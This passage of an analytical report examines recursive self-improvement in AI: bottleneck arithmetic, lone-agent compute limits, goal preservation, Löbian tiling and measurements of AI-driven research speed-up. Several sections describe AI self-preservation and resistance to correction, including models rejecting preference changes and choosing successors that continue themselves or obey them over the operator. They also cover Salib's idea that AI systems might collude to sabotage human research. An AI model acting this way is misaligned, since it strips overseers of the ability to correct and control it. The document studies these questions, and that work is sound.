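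Training also needs data. According to Chan and colleagues, the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support the current rate of progress after 2028. In AI research, agents can produce some of the missing data by trying changes and measuring the results. In fields such as biology, they would have to wait for slower and more expensive experiments. An improver could therefore keep getting better at AI research while its other abilities lagged. Cunningham and colleagues call this a "narrow" acceleration. It would fall short of premise 5, in which agents' general abilities end up far beyond people's.

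### Steps that people still have to do

The calculations so far assume that AI does all the research. Until then, Amdahl's law limits the gain from partial automation, just as it limits the gain from running more copies. If AI does 80% of the work 50 times as fast and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole project goes

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/50) ≈ 4.6 times as fast.

Even infinitely fast AI would raise this only to 5. Automating 95% of the work at the original speed would raise it to about 14.5, so after a certain point, automating more tasks helps more than speeding up those already automated.

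The same limit applies to the parts of a program. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. A tenfold improvement in that process cuts the cost of training by a factor of 1.8, and no improvement to it can cut the cost by more than a factor of two. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up until the part that AI cannot improve accounts for most of the cost.

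Programming is the research task that AI has changed most. Cunningham and colleagues report that lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Suppose that engineers used to spend half their time on code, and that research needs code and other work in fixed proportions. Even if coding then took no time at all, engineers could do only twice as much of each, so an eightfold rise in equally useful code would be impossible. Either the other work limits research less strictly than this, or much of the new code is of little use.

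A common intermediate assumption is that research output is proportional to the square root of the product of code and other work. If other work stays the same, eight times as much code makes researchers about 2.8 times (√8) as productive. But AI often writes longer code for the same purpose. If its code is 1.8 times as long, the useful amount of code has risen only about 4.4-fold, and researchers are about 2.1 times as productive.

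More productive researchers still have no more computing power than before. If labour and computing power contribute equally, a 2.8-fold gain in labour makes research only about 1.7 times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues also collect self-reported productivity gains, which range from 1.4-fold to about fourfold.

Tadepalli asks whether the share of work that only people can do is shrinking fast enough. He uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. If people still did 20% of the work, two doublings would reduce their share to about 3%.

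Tadepalli also uses a less strict limit than Amdahl's law, which caps the speed-up at 5 when people still do 20% of the tasks. He lets abundant output on some tasks partly make up for scarce output on others, with σ = 0.61. This raises the cap to about 62, although a company would need almost unlimited AI labour to reach it.

In his model, progress accelerates on fixed hardware only if two kinds of returns are both above 1. He estimates that the first, r, is 1.07 and that the second, which measures how quickly automation raises the cap set by human work, is 3.45. When he varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. He stresses that this is not a probability, because it depends on ranges he chose. The more reliable result is that r was the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so slow gains in efficiency are a more likely obstacle than tasks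 that AI cannot do.

That conclusion assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. OpenAI's figures give reason to doubt this, since its agents' success depended more on the kind of task than on its length. A few short tasks that need good judgement could remain a bottleneck long after agents have mastered month-long programming projects. Tadepalli also leaves out computing power for experiments and training.

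Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the feedback is already strong enough to sustain an acceleration without full automation. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Raising the score by one point through better software requires about a 15% gain in efficiency. If r is 1, each point must therefore make research at least 15% more productive to sustain an acceleration. From reported gains among engineers, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and that this figure is rising.

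By this calculation, AI progress is not yet accelerating on its own. But if r were 2 instead of 1, the threshold would be about 8%, and AI would already have passed it. In a research note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors say that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### A lone agent with little hardware

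These estimates concern companies with huge numbers of chips. For an agent working alone, research effort is its hardware C multiplied by its software efficiency S. Since C is fixed, r is the same as for a company, and progress still accelerates if r is above 1. But the growth rate includes the factor C^λ, so an agent with less hardware takes longer over each step.

Suppose a company with 10,000 times as much hardware as the agent doubles its software efficiency in a month. If the agent starts with the same software and works without outside help, its first doubling takes 10,000 months at λ = 1, or more than 800 years. At λ = 0.5 it takes 100 months, because the company wastes much of its extra labour on duplicated work. In either case, r could be well above 1 without anything like an explosion on a human timescale.

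On a good server, the agent would be limited by how many experiments it could run before it was limited by how much it could think. If the eight-chip machine in the Fudan copying tests generated text as efficiently as it could train, it could produce about 1,200 researcher-days of text every day. That text would be worth as much as the researchers' own work only if the model worked at an expert's level, which the Fudan models did not. But the same machine would need about 250 years to retrain its model, so a lone agent would depend even more than a company on whether thinking can replace experiments. With only the 15 television boxes in Zhou and Freeman's test, the agent's thinking would be limited too, since one researcher-day of text would take about two weeks to generate.

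Such an agent could still improve its scaffold, as ELITE did for about $8, until it reached the limits of its model. It could also fine-tune a small model. Beyond that, it would probably gain most by adopting other people's work. Forethought estimates that software efficiency across the field doubles about every six months, so an agent that could obtain all the new methods and models would become about four times as efficient each year without doing any research. After four years at that rate, the 250-year training run would take about one year on the same machine, but by then companies would be training much better models.

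## Why an agent would improve itself, and whether its goals survive

In almost every experiment described so far, researchers told the agent to improve something. An agent without such instructions would need its own reason to build a more capable successor, and it would have to consider what that successor might do. Chalmers thought motivation was the most likely thing to stop a series of self-improving systems. Other writers disagree about whether an agent's motives would lead it to improve itself or to refrain.

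### Almost any goal gives a reason to improve

The best-known argument that agents would improve themselves unprompted comes from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he uses "drive" for a tendency that will appear in advanced AI systems of any design unless something explicitly counteracts it. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrated the idea with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A more efficient algorithm would help the robot in every later game, so it has a reason to rewrite its software even though nobody gave it that goal. An agent with nearly any other long-term goal would have the same reason to improve itself.

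If a rewrite accidentally changed the robot's goal, even subtly, the new version might spend the rest of its existence pursuing something the old version considered worthless. Omohundro imagines a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. He therefore expects agents to study themselves closely before changing anything, state their goals explicitly, and protect those goals from modification.

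Suppose the robot expects to play for 1,000 more days, and could spend 20 of them on an upgrade that lets it win 10% more games a day. The remaining 980 days would then be worth 1,078 days at the old rate. If the upgrade has a probability p of ruining the robot's goal, the expected value is 1,078 × (1 − p), which is more than 1,000 only if p is below about 7%. If the upgrade let the robot win ten times as many games a day, the limit would be almost 90%. An agent that maximises an expected total would therefore accept a large risk to its goal if the gain were large enough.

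The argument for guarding a goal works only if the agent foresees how a change will affect its later choices and judges the result by its present goal. It also depends on what the goal refers to. If the robot's goal is to increase the number in a register that counts its wins, it can edit the register and stop playing chess. Omohundro lists three other exceptions. An agent might have a goal that refers to its own stored goal, delete parts of a goal that takes up too much memory, or adopt a desire for revenge so that others will believe its threats.

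Omohundro doubts that designers could prevent self-improvement with barriers. If they made an agent averse to editing its own code, it could build another agent to do the work. But he assumes a system that consistently chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal. Current agents take most of their goals from a user's instructions, and it is uncertain how far they have lasting goals of their own.

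### The successor as a rival

People worry that a more capable AI with different goals would take resources they need and resist being switched off. An AI would have the same reason to worry about its successor.

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans made this argument with a formal model of an economy in which stronger agents can take everything from weaker ones. An AI that makes paperclips starts with no strength. Gans assumes that it can improve only by switching on specialised AIs, and that to gain strength it must switch on one that specialises in power. That AI would use everything it could seize to gain more power, including the paperclip AI's own resources. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips instead of some, so it never switches the power-seeking AI on.

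Despite this result, the paperclip AI in the model would still switch on a research specialist, because the specialist could not seize its resources. Better and better research agents could follow, as long as their research skill gave them no power. That condition is doubtful for agents that program, since programming skill also helps them break into other computers.

Gans considers whether the paperclip AI could tell the power-seeking AI to hand over whatever it gained. He says the power-seeking AI could never be sure it had enough power, so it might keep accumulating more at its maker's expense. His result would not hold if an AI could increase its own power while binding itself to its original goal, but he leaves open whether that is possible.

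In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib drops the assumption about specialised helpers and starts with an AI that earns a reward for each paperclip it makes. If it gives a stronger successor a copy of this rule, the successor earns rewards only for its own paperclips, so the two compete for metal. They could share a single reward that counts both their paperclips, but the successor might still learn a different goal.

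A successor's goals may differ from the original AI's because of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system learns to pursue something that merely accompanied the reward during training. The original AI might value bending metal into paperclips because bending always brought a reward. Its successor might find casting more efficient and come to value that instead. The successor would make more paperclips, but the original AI would regard the metal as wasted.

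Salib cites an experiment in which an agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Chests outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was useful. When researchers put the agent in an environment with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key. An AI that wanted to pass on such a learned goal could not simply copy it into a new model, because the goal is spread across billions of weights that nobody can fully interpret.

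Salib's prediction depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities. He thinks recognising the danger is easiest, since most people can follow the argument. Improving AI is harder, and aligning a more capable system, which means giving it the intended goals, is hardest. If AI systems acquire them in this order, they will be able to improve themselves before they can do so safely. He expects them to hold back, so that progress pauses at roughly human level unless people push it further.

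An agent might be able to improve itself before it understands what goals its successor might have. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved its agents by trial and error, which doesn't require that understanding. Salib accepts that improvement could happen by accident, but considers accidental improvement less reliable than deliberate research.

### Why an agent might go ahead anyway

An agent might find upgrades that barely affect its goals, such as faster chips, more efficient arithmetic or temporary copies that it deletes after each task. Salib agrees that better hardware is a relatively safe upgrade, although he thinks a very large speed-up could change an agent's priorities. The agent could also make small changes, test each one and keep a backup. But a successor whose goals had changed would have no reason to restore the backup, so the original would have to keep control until the tests were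 finished.

Some goals may also be easier to pass on than others. A count of paperclips is simpler to write down and check than human wellbeing. Caution might therefore restrain well-meaning agents more than agents with simple, harmful goals. Even if an agent learned how to align its successor, it would align it with its own goals, which might not be what people want.

Other agents might not mind being replaced. Omohundro's robot protects itself only so that it can keep playing chess, and a better player with the same goal would serve that purpose. Salib agrees that an agent might willingly give way to a successor that shared its highest priorities. However, he expects most agents to have goals that refer to themselves, such as "maximise the metal that I bend", because training rewards each agent for its own actions. This inference is weak because his own account of misgeneralisation implies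 that the form of the reward does not determine what the agent learns to value.

Competition could also lead a cautious agent to build a successor. Suppose an agent thinks there is an 80% chance that its developers will soon replace it with an unrelated model that does not share its goal. If it does nothing, its goal has a 20% chance of surviving, so a successor with only a 30% chance of sharing the goal would be the better option.

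Salib replies that AI systems might cooperate to avoid such races. They could reveal their code to one another, exact copies could predict each other's choices, and there would be few systems to coordinate at first. He suggests they might even sabotage human research to prevent stronger models. Without such sabotage, their reluctance would have little effect, because a company can train its next model without the current one's consent.

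### Why proof does not supply the missing trust

An agent could build a successor safely if it could prove that the successor would act well. It cannot check each future action, because predicting them all would require it to be as good at choosing actions as the successor. *Vingean reflection*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, compares this with the chess computer Deep Blue. People could not predict Deep Blue's exact moves, but they knew how it searched for them, so they could justifiably believe that it was trying to win. Vingean reflection is this kind of abstract reasoning about a mind similar to one's own.

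The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, tried to make such reasoning precise. Its *New report* (2015) announced a paper by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about its future versions.

The main obstacle is logical. Let T be a proof system, such as the usual axioms of arithmetic, and let □φ mean "T proves φ". Agent A takes an action only when T proves that the action is safe. It wants to build agent B, which follows the same rule with the same T.

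1. A knows that B will take an action b only if □safe(b), meaning that T proves b is safe.
2. A cannot foresee which actions B will choose, so it needs a general reason to believe they are safe.
3. The natural reason is that whatever T proves safe really is safe. A would have to prove □safe(b) → safe(b) for every possible b, using only T.
4. Löb's theorem shows that if T proves □φ → φ, then T also proves φ.
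5. If T proved the statement in step 3 for every action, it would therefore prove that every action is safe, including harmful ones.

So A cannot approve B in this way unless T is useless as a test of safety. The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. Gödel showed how to construct such self-referring sentences.

- If T proves ψ, it also proves □ψ → φ, and it can verify its own proof of ψ. It can therefore prove φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
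- Now suppose T proves □φ → φ. Together with the previous line, this gives □ψ → φ.
- But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T has proved ψ.
- T can verify that proof, which gives □ψ, and φ follows.

A could approve B if A used a stronger system than B. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the assumption that everything T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, which can trust one that uses T₈, and so on. The tenth successor uses T₀ and cannot approve any further successor by this method, not even an exact copy of itself. A Gödel machine would face a similar difficulty if it tried to justify a new proof searcher by trusting that searcher's proofs.

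### Attempts at repair

Researchers call a design "tiling" if an agent can approve successors built on the same principles, so that the pattern can repeat indefinitely. *Loebian cooperation in the tiling agents problem* proposes that an agent compare a successor's safety with its own instead of requiring absolute safety. In a game that an agent can lose, program X accepts program Y if the axioms of arithmetic prove that Y cannot lose in fewer steps than X. X is built so that it cannot lose in one step, so Y cannot either. Handing over to Y is therefore safe, so X cannot lose in two steps, and neither can Y. The same reasoning extends to any number of steps.

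X can accept a copy of itself because it only has to prove that X cannot lose in fewer steps than X, which is trivial. X never has to prove that the axioms are sound, because the people who analyse the system from outside assume it. But the method needs an exact definition of losing, and losing a game is much easier to define than harming people.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski takes a different approach, based on Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Tiling results might therefore be much simpler for agents that assign probabilities instead of requiring proofs. Demski sketches some of the mathematics for this and says that tiling theorems are still far from giving significant practical advice.

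Realistic agents would also make mistakes about their own future choices. The working notes *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* show that, in one tiling result, such an error reaches the conclusion unchanged in size. That is better than if it grew, but the agent still has to learn enough for the error to approach zero for every self-modification it considers.

Löb's theorem rules out one simple way to guarantee safety through an unlimited series of successors. It does not stop current agents from building successors, because those agents rely on tests, not proofs. Programmers also routinely prove useful facts about particular programs, although no method can do so for every program.

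### What language models choose for a successor

In October 2026, Hao and Ho at Emory University tested whether a model's idea of what it is affects the successor it chooses to build (*The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*). They trained five models with downloadable weights on statements about what the model is. One version of each model learned that it is its weights, and others learned that they are the running process, the whole model family, their goal or their preferences. Each version trained on 1,200 short dialogues, filtered to remove any preferences, intentions or value judgements.

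The researchers then told each version that it was developing a more capable successor at the operator's request and would retire afterwards. It could train the successor to see itself as the model's continuation, to put the model's instructions above the operator's, or to follow the operator. In a separate test, the model prepared training data with six equal groups of examples, where each group expressed a different identity. It could keep the groups as they were or increase one to half of the data. The table shows averages across the five models.

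| What the model learned that it is | Successor continues the model | Successor obeys the model first | Successor follows the operator | Model increases the group for its own identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added identity | 4% | 0% | 96% | – |
| Its weights | 11% | 4% | 85% | 77% |
| The running process | 10% | 4% | 86% | 69% |
| The model family | 48% | 8% | 43% | 88% |
| Its goal | 44% | 10% | 46% | 77% |
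| Its preferences | 43% | 17% | 41% | 67% |

A newly trained successor has different weights and runs as a new process, but it can belong to the same family or have the same goal or preferences. Models that could identify with the successor were much more likely to make it their continuation. This affects Salib's argument, since an agent has less reason to fear a successor it regards as itself. In another test, models that identified with their goal approved 95% of proposals to shut them down and hand their work to an identical system, compared with 47% for the original models.

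Hao and Ho describe choosing continuation as going against the operator's instruction. However, their printed scenario leaves the decision to the model, so a model that chose continuation did not disobey anyone. Only the second option clearly reduces the operator's authority, and no version chose it more than 17% of the time on average.

When models could pass on their goal or preferences to a successor, those that identified with them did so at least 96% of the time. But in a further test, three of the models configured a successor for an unrelated system, and the trained versions chose almost the same way. The models may therefore have favoured continuity in general, rather than trying to preserve themselves in particular.

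Four of the five original models approved copying themselves at most 3% of the time, and most of their trained versions did so far more often. The fifth, Google's Gemma, approved 69% of the time before training and at most 12% afterwards. All the tests were multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations, and the researchers trained each version only once. The results are good evidence that a few statements about identity can change a model's stated choices, but weak evidence about what an agent would do with control over a real training run.

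### How small flaws could grow

An agent that wants to preserve its goals may still fail. If each generation has a 99% chance of passing on a goal intact, the goal has a 93% chance of surviving seven generations and a 61% chance of surviving 49, the number in Chalmers's hundredfold example.

Goals could also change gradually. *Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift* (2026), a blog post, describes the self-improvement loop as a channel for error. A simple model shows when such errors would grow. Let d(n) be the distance between the goals of generation n and the goals that the developers intended. Each generation passes on its existing deviation multiplied by k, and adds a new error e:

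d(n+1) = k × d(n) + e.

If the first agent has the right goals and e is one unit, the deviation develops as follows:

| Generations | k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.4 | 5 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 10 | 26 |
| 30 | 5.0 | 30 | 1,182 |

The table assumes that all the errors point in the same direction. If they were random and k were 1, they would partly cancel, and the typical deviation after 30 generations would be about 5.5 units. Even a constant deviation could become more harmful, because a more capable agent can do more to pursue a flawed goal.

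A value of k above 1 is plausible when an agent chooses its successor's training data. In Hao and Ho's test, a model raised the share of the group of examples for its own identity from a sixth to a half. If an agent did the same with examples that reflected a flaw, the next generation might learn the flaw more strongly. An agent that also judged the result might miss the change, or even reward it.

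For k to fall below 1, something outside the loop has to correct each generation towards the intended goals. Developers would have to compare every successor with the original standard, because a comparison with the previous generation could miss slow drift. If they allowed each successor to differ from its predecessor by one unit, 30 successors could all pass while the total deviation reached 30 units. The tests would also have to detect flaws that the agent could otherwise hide, and the corrections would have to remove more of the inherited deviation than training restored.

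Drift could also stay limited without correction if new errors shrank quickly enough. With k equal to 1, a first error of one unit and each later error half the one before, the total would never exceed two units. Errors of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on also approach zero, but their total grows without limit.

In Omohundro's account, goal protection would reduce new errors but preserve any flaw the first agent had. People could correct that flaw only if the agent let them change its goals. Hao and Ho tested whether models would accept a proposal to replace their preferences with others that met the team's requirements equally well. Four of the five original models rejected it in 94% to 100% of their clear answers, and the fifth mostly declined to answer. The models may simply have been cautious about an unexplained change to a working service, and the test did not show whether they would resist a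 correction if given a good reason for it.

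## How this compares with mainstream views of recursive self-improvement

The agent in this argument improves its own system more or less alone. Many forecasters and people in AI companies now picture improvement in a company's whole research process, which includes thousands of AI agents, the staff who direct them, the data centres and the results of earlier experiments. In their version, each new model does more of the work, so the next one may arrive sooner.

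| | Lone self-copying agent | Company research process |
|---|---|---|
| What improves | The agent's own base system, then its successor's | Models, training methods, data and tools across the company |
| Who directs the work | The agent | Staff, although they make a shrinking share of the decisions |
| Resources | Whatever the agent has or can obtain | Data centres, billions of dollars, skilled staff and private data |
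| Speed | Hours to weeks in early accounts, but possibly centuries on one small machine | Months to years |
| Warning signs | Perhaps none that outsiders could see | Faster gains on tests, more AI-written code, more AI use by researchers |
| Main danger | A system passes human ability before anyone can react | People lose track of work they officially direct, or a few of them gain enormous power |

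Agent A, from the earlier example, falls between the two columns because it does the research alone but uses its company's chips. A company could also move from the second column towards the first by handing its agents one decision after another, until its staff only approve what the agents propose.

### One project or the whole economy

In a 2008 debate with Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky defended the view that takeoff would be fast and local, meaning that it would happen quickly and a single project would pull far ahead of the rest of the world. A faster takeoff is more likely to be local because rivals have less time to copy the leader. If AI ability doubles every year, a project that is one month ahead is about 6% more capable than its rivals. If ability doubles every week, the same lead makes it about 20 times as capable.

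Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects a more gradual change. In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, he predicts that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Even this gradual change would be fast, since a four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will build one that is mediocre at it. People will use the mediocre one, so the world will already be changing quickly when the excellent one arrives, and its makers will have less of a lead. Soares and others rely on a comparison with chimpanzees, but Christiano replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy gains in those abilities unused. Developers work hard on whatever is useful,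 so they should find such gains earlier and in smaller steps.

The early part of this prediction has held up well. STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and the agents in Prime Intellect's contest are all mediocre improvers, and they appeared years before anything that could run the whole process. But Christiano measures change by the world economy, so rapid progress inside AI companies does not confirm the rest of the prediction.

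Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, thinks the gradual trend may not apply to the AI that becomes superintelligent. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), he predicts that a different kind of AI will reach superintelligence and that language models will not. He bases this on the human brain, which he believes learns by a fairly simple method that researchers have not yet discovered. A system that used this method would need far less computing power than today's largest models. Byrnes expects that getting from the first impressive version to one that far exceeds people will take very little further research, so the jump could be sudden even without recursive self-improvement.

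If Byrnes is right, a small group could cause a local takeoff after all, and trends in language models would give little warning of it. His view is hard to test in advance because nobody has built the system he describes. The brain shows that general intelligence can run on about 20 watts, but researchers can't infer from this how close they are to finding the method.

### What the companies expect

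*From AGI to ASI*, a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes several routes from human-level AI to a system more capable than a large organisation of people: making current systems bigger, developing a new kind of AI such as the one Byrnes expects, combining many agents into a collective, and recursive improvement. These could happen together. In recursive improvement, better research lets a company run its AI faster, run more of it and make it more capable. The loop can start long before full automation, for example when one model prepares better training data for the next.

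The paper estimates that effective computing power, which combines hardware and software efficiency, grows about tenfold a year. Each year, computing power per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined growth of about 11-fold. AI that does research mainly speeds up the improvement in algorithms. If that improvement doubled on a logarithmic scale, from threefold to ninefold a year, effective computing power would grow about 34-fold a year, which is only about 1.5 times as fast on the same scale.

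The DeepMind researchers do not predict how much this computing power will increase AI ability. If each equal gain in ability requires a tenfold increase in computing power, progress stays steady. If ability rises in proportion to computing power, it grows exponentially, and a strong feedback loop could make it grow faster still. They expect any such acceleration to level off eventually, at a point nobody yet knows.

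Anthropic describes several possible futures. In one, progress stalls, either because good research judgement does not come from more data and computing power, or because chips and electricity run short. The company considers this unlikely because improvement has not yet slowed in any of the abilities it measures. In another, AI does most of the development while people choose the directions and judge the results, and a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. In a further stage, which the essay calls "closing the loop", agents build and train models themselves, and Claude continuously improves itself.

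The second future is the company-level picture. Closing the loop would be much closer to the scenario in the lone-agent argument, except that the agent would have all of a leading company's resources from the start.

The loop does not depend on whether an agent wants a successor, because a company also has its own reasons to continue. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) examines the document Anthropic submitted to regulators before selling shares to the public. In his reading, closing the loop is the company's core business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to do so.

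### Chollet's objection

The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the lone-agent picture in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. He argues that intelligence is always adapted to particular problems, and that a mind's surroundings limit what it can achieve. For example, a person with an exceptional brain who grew up without language or schooling would accomplish little. Chollet thinks most human ability lies outside the brain, in books, tools, institutions and other people, so an isolated mind could not improve itself very far.

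He adds that civilisation already improves itself recursively, since science produces instruments and computers that help with more science. Yet he sees roughly steady progress that requires exponentially growing effort. Bottlenecks appear elsewhere in the system whenever one part gets better.

Yudkowsky replied that human intelligence evolved for life on the savannah but turned out to be general enough for physics and space travel. This answers the claim that intelligence stays tied to its original problems well, but it is less effective against the claim that intelligence depends on its surroundings, because the people who reached the Moon also relied on a large industrial society.

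Chollet's objection is stronger against the lone agent than against the company, because a company's research process includes the tools, records and colleagues that a lone agent would lack. His argument about bottlenecks still applies to the company, but outsiders can try to measure whether the bottlenecks are strong enough to cancel the gains.

### How much of the work AI already does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company's August risk report also attributed a "large majority" of new production code to Claude.

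The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output using its Mythos Preview model with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. People also did jobs they would otherwise have skipped, which raises output but doesn't necessarily bring the next model closer. In April, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of software error a thousandfold. The supervising engineer estimated that this work would have taken a person four years.

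Claude has also improved at less well-defined tasks. In May 2026 it completed 76% of the most open-ended programming sessions without correction, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another Claude model judged these sessions, so the figure's reliability depends on how accurately that model judged them.

Anthropic also tested research judgement. It found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them to suggest the next step. A Claude model that knew how the session had ended compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

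The test includes only moments when people chose badly, so it does not show that Claude has better judgement than researchers. A model that did better than they did in 64% of those moments could still do worse in all the others. The rise from 51% to 64% is more informative because each model was tested on the same moments.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

Those figures all come from the company itself. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave an outside view in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's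 models for the work but no payment.

The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year before. That claim is broader, because many important tasks are not well specified.

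The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to Bot Mutiny, scores on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choice of method adds about as much uncertainty as the noise in the scores.

When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later speed-up, or that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies do. The first explanation would make 1.9 an overestimate, while the second would mainly affect comparisons between companies.

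METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled, this means it would have risen by only about 20% without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change, but thinks that factors other than AI contributed to the initial speed-up in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, though researchers had seen "signs of life".

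Readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. Even people who saw the evidence disagreed about what it meant, because much of it had several plausible interpretations. Bot Mutiny reports that, before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities.

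The assessment is still valuable because METR could look at unreleased models and report that it found the redacted evidence persuasive. It is good evidence that progress at Anthropic sped up, but weaker evidence about the cause, where the public has to trust METR's judgement.

### Other explanations for the speed-up

Two critics accept that progress became faster but doubt that AI deserves 80% of the credit.

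Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the chips that researchers use for experiments. These are different from the training compute that METR ruled out. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy them more experiments as well. Tadepalli uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

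If labour and research compute both double, the pace of progress also doubles. Doubling labour alone would make progress only 1.46 times as fast (2^0.55), so by this measure AI's labour accounts for 46% of the gain. Tadepalli's own estimate of AI's share is also below half.

If AI caused the company to buy the extra chips, a forecast of the company's progress can reasonably credit AI with their effect. This reasoning doesn't extend to a lone agent, because such an agent could not order more chips whenever it became more productive.

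*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread on LessWrong, proposes a different cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning. Anthropic's models had a similar speed-up, but not until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same training method later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, since the agents of 2024 were not good enough.

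This theory would also help explain the lower figure across all developers, because METR's baseline starts in March 2024 and so already contains most of OpenAI's faster period. A single change of method should increase the pace only once. The theory therefore becomes less plausible if Anthropic's progress keeps getting faster, while METR's explanation becomes less plausible if the pace stays where it is.

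Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes METR's estimate at face value and works out how much AI must be helping. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument has three steps:

1. Software is only one source of progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast to double the total. With the growth rates from *From AGI to ASI*, it has to improve about 3.2 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
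2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments do not speed up, labour has to grow by the square of the improvement, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more labour each month. This brings Cotra's estimate to about 10.

A tenfold gain would be like giving each researcher ten working days for every actual day. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report a gain of about twelvefold, well above the fourfold median in the March survey.

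Tadepalli's criticism applies to the second step. If software improves three times as fast and research compute has doubled relative to its old trend, labour needs to grow only 4.5-fold instead of ninefold. The self-reports do not resolve this, because people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

Cotra adds that a simple extrapolation of the compounding would lead to superintelligence within a year. Under the growth model described earlier, that happens only if returns to research stay high enough throughout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR reported no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, specifies that METR's finding covers only the next year.

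### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for automated research and development, which the company can meet in either of two ways, as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The first is to have a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is to "observe or expect" two years' worth of normal progress in one year. This second way also requires that automation be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and that the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

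In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of two. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the figures in the private version of the report. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking the July models had not crossed the threshold.

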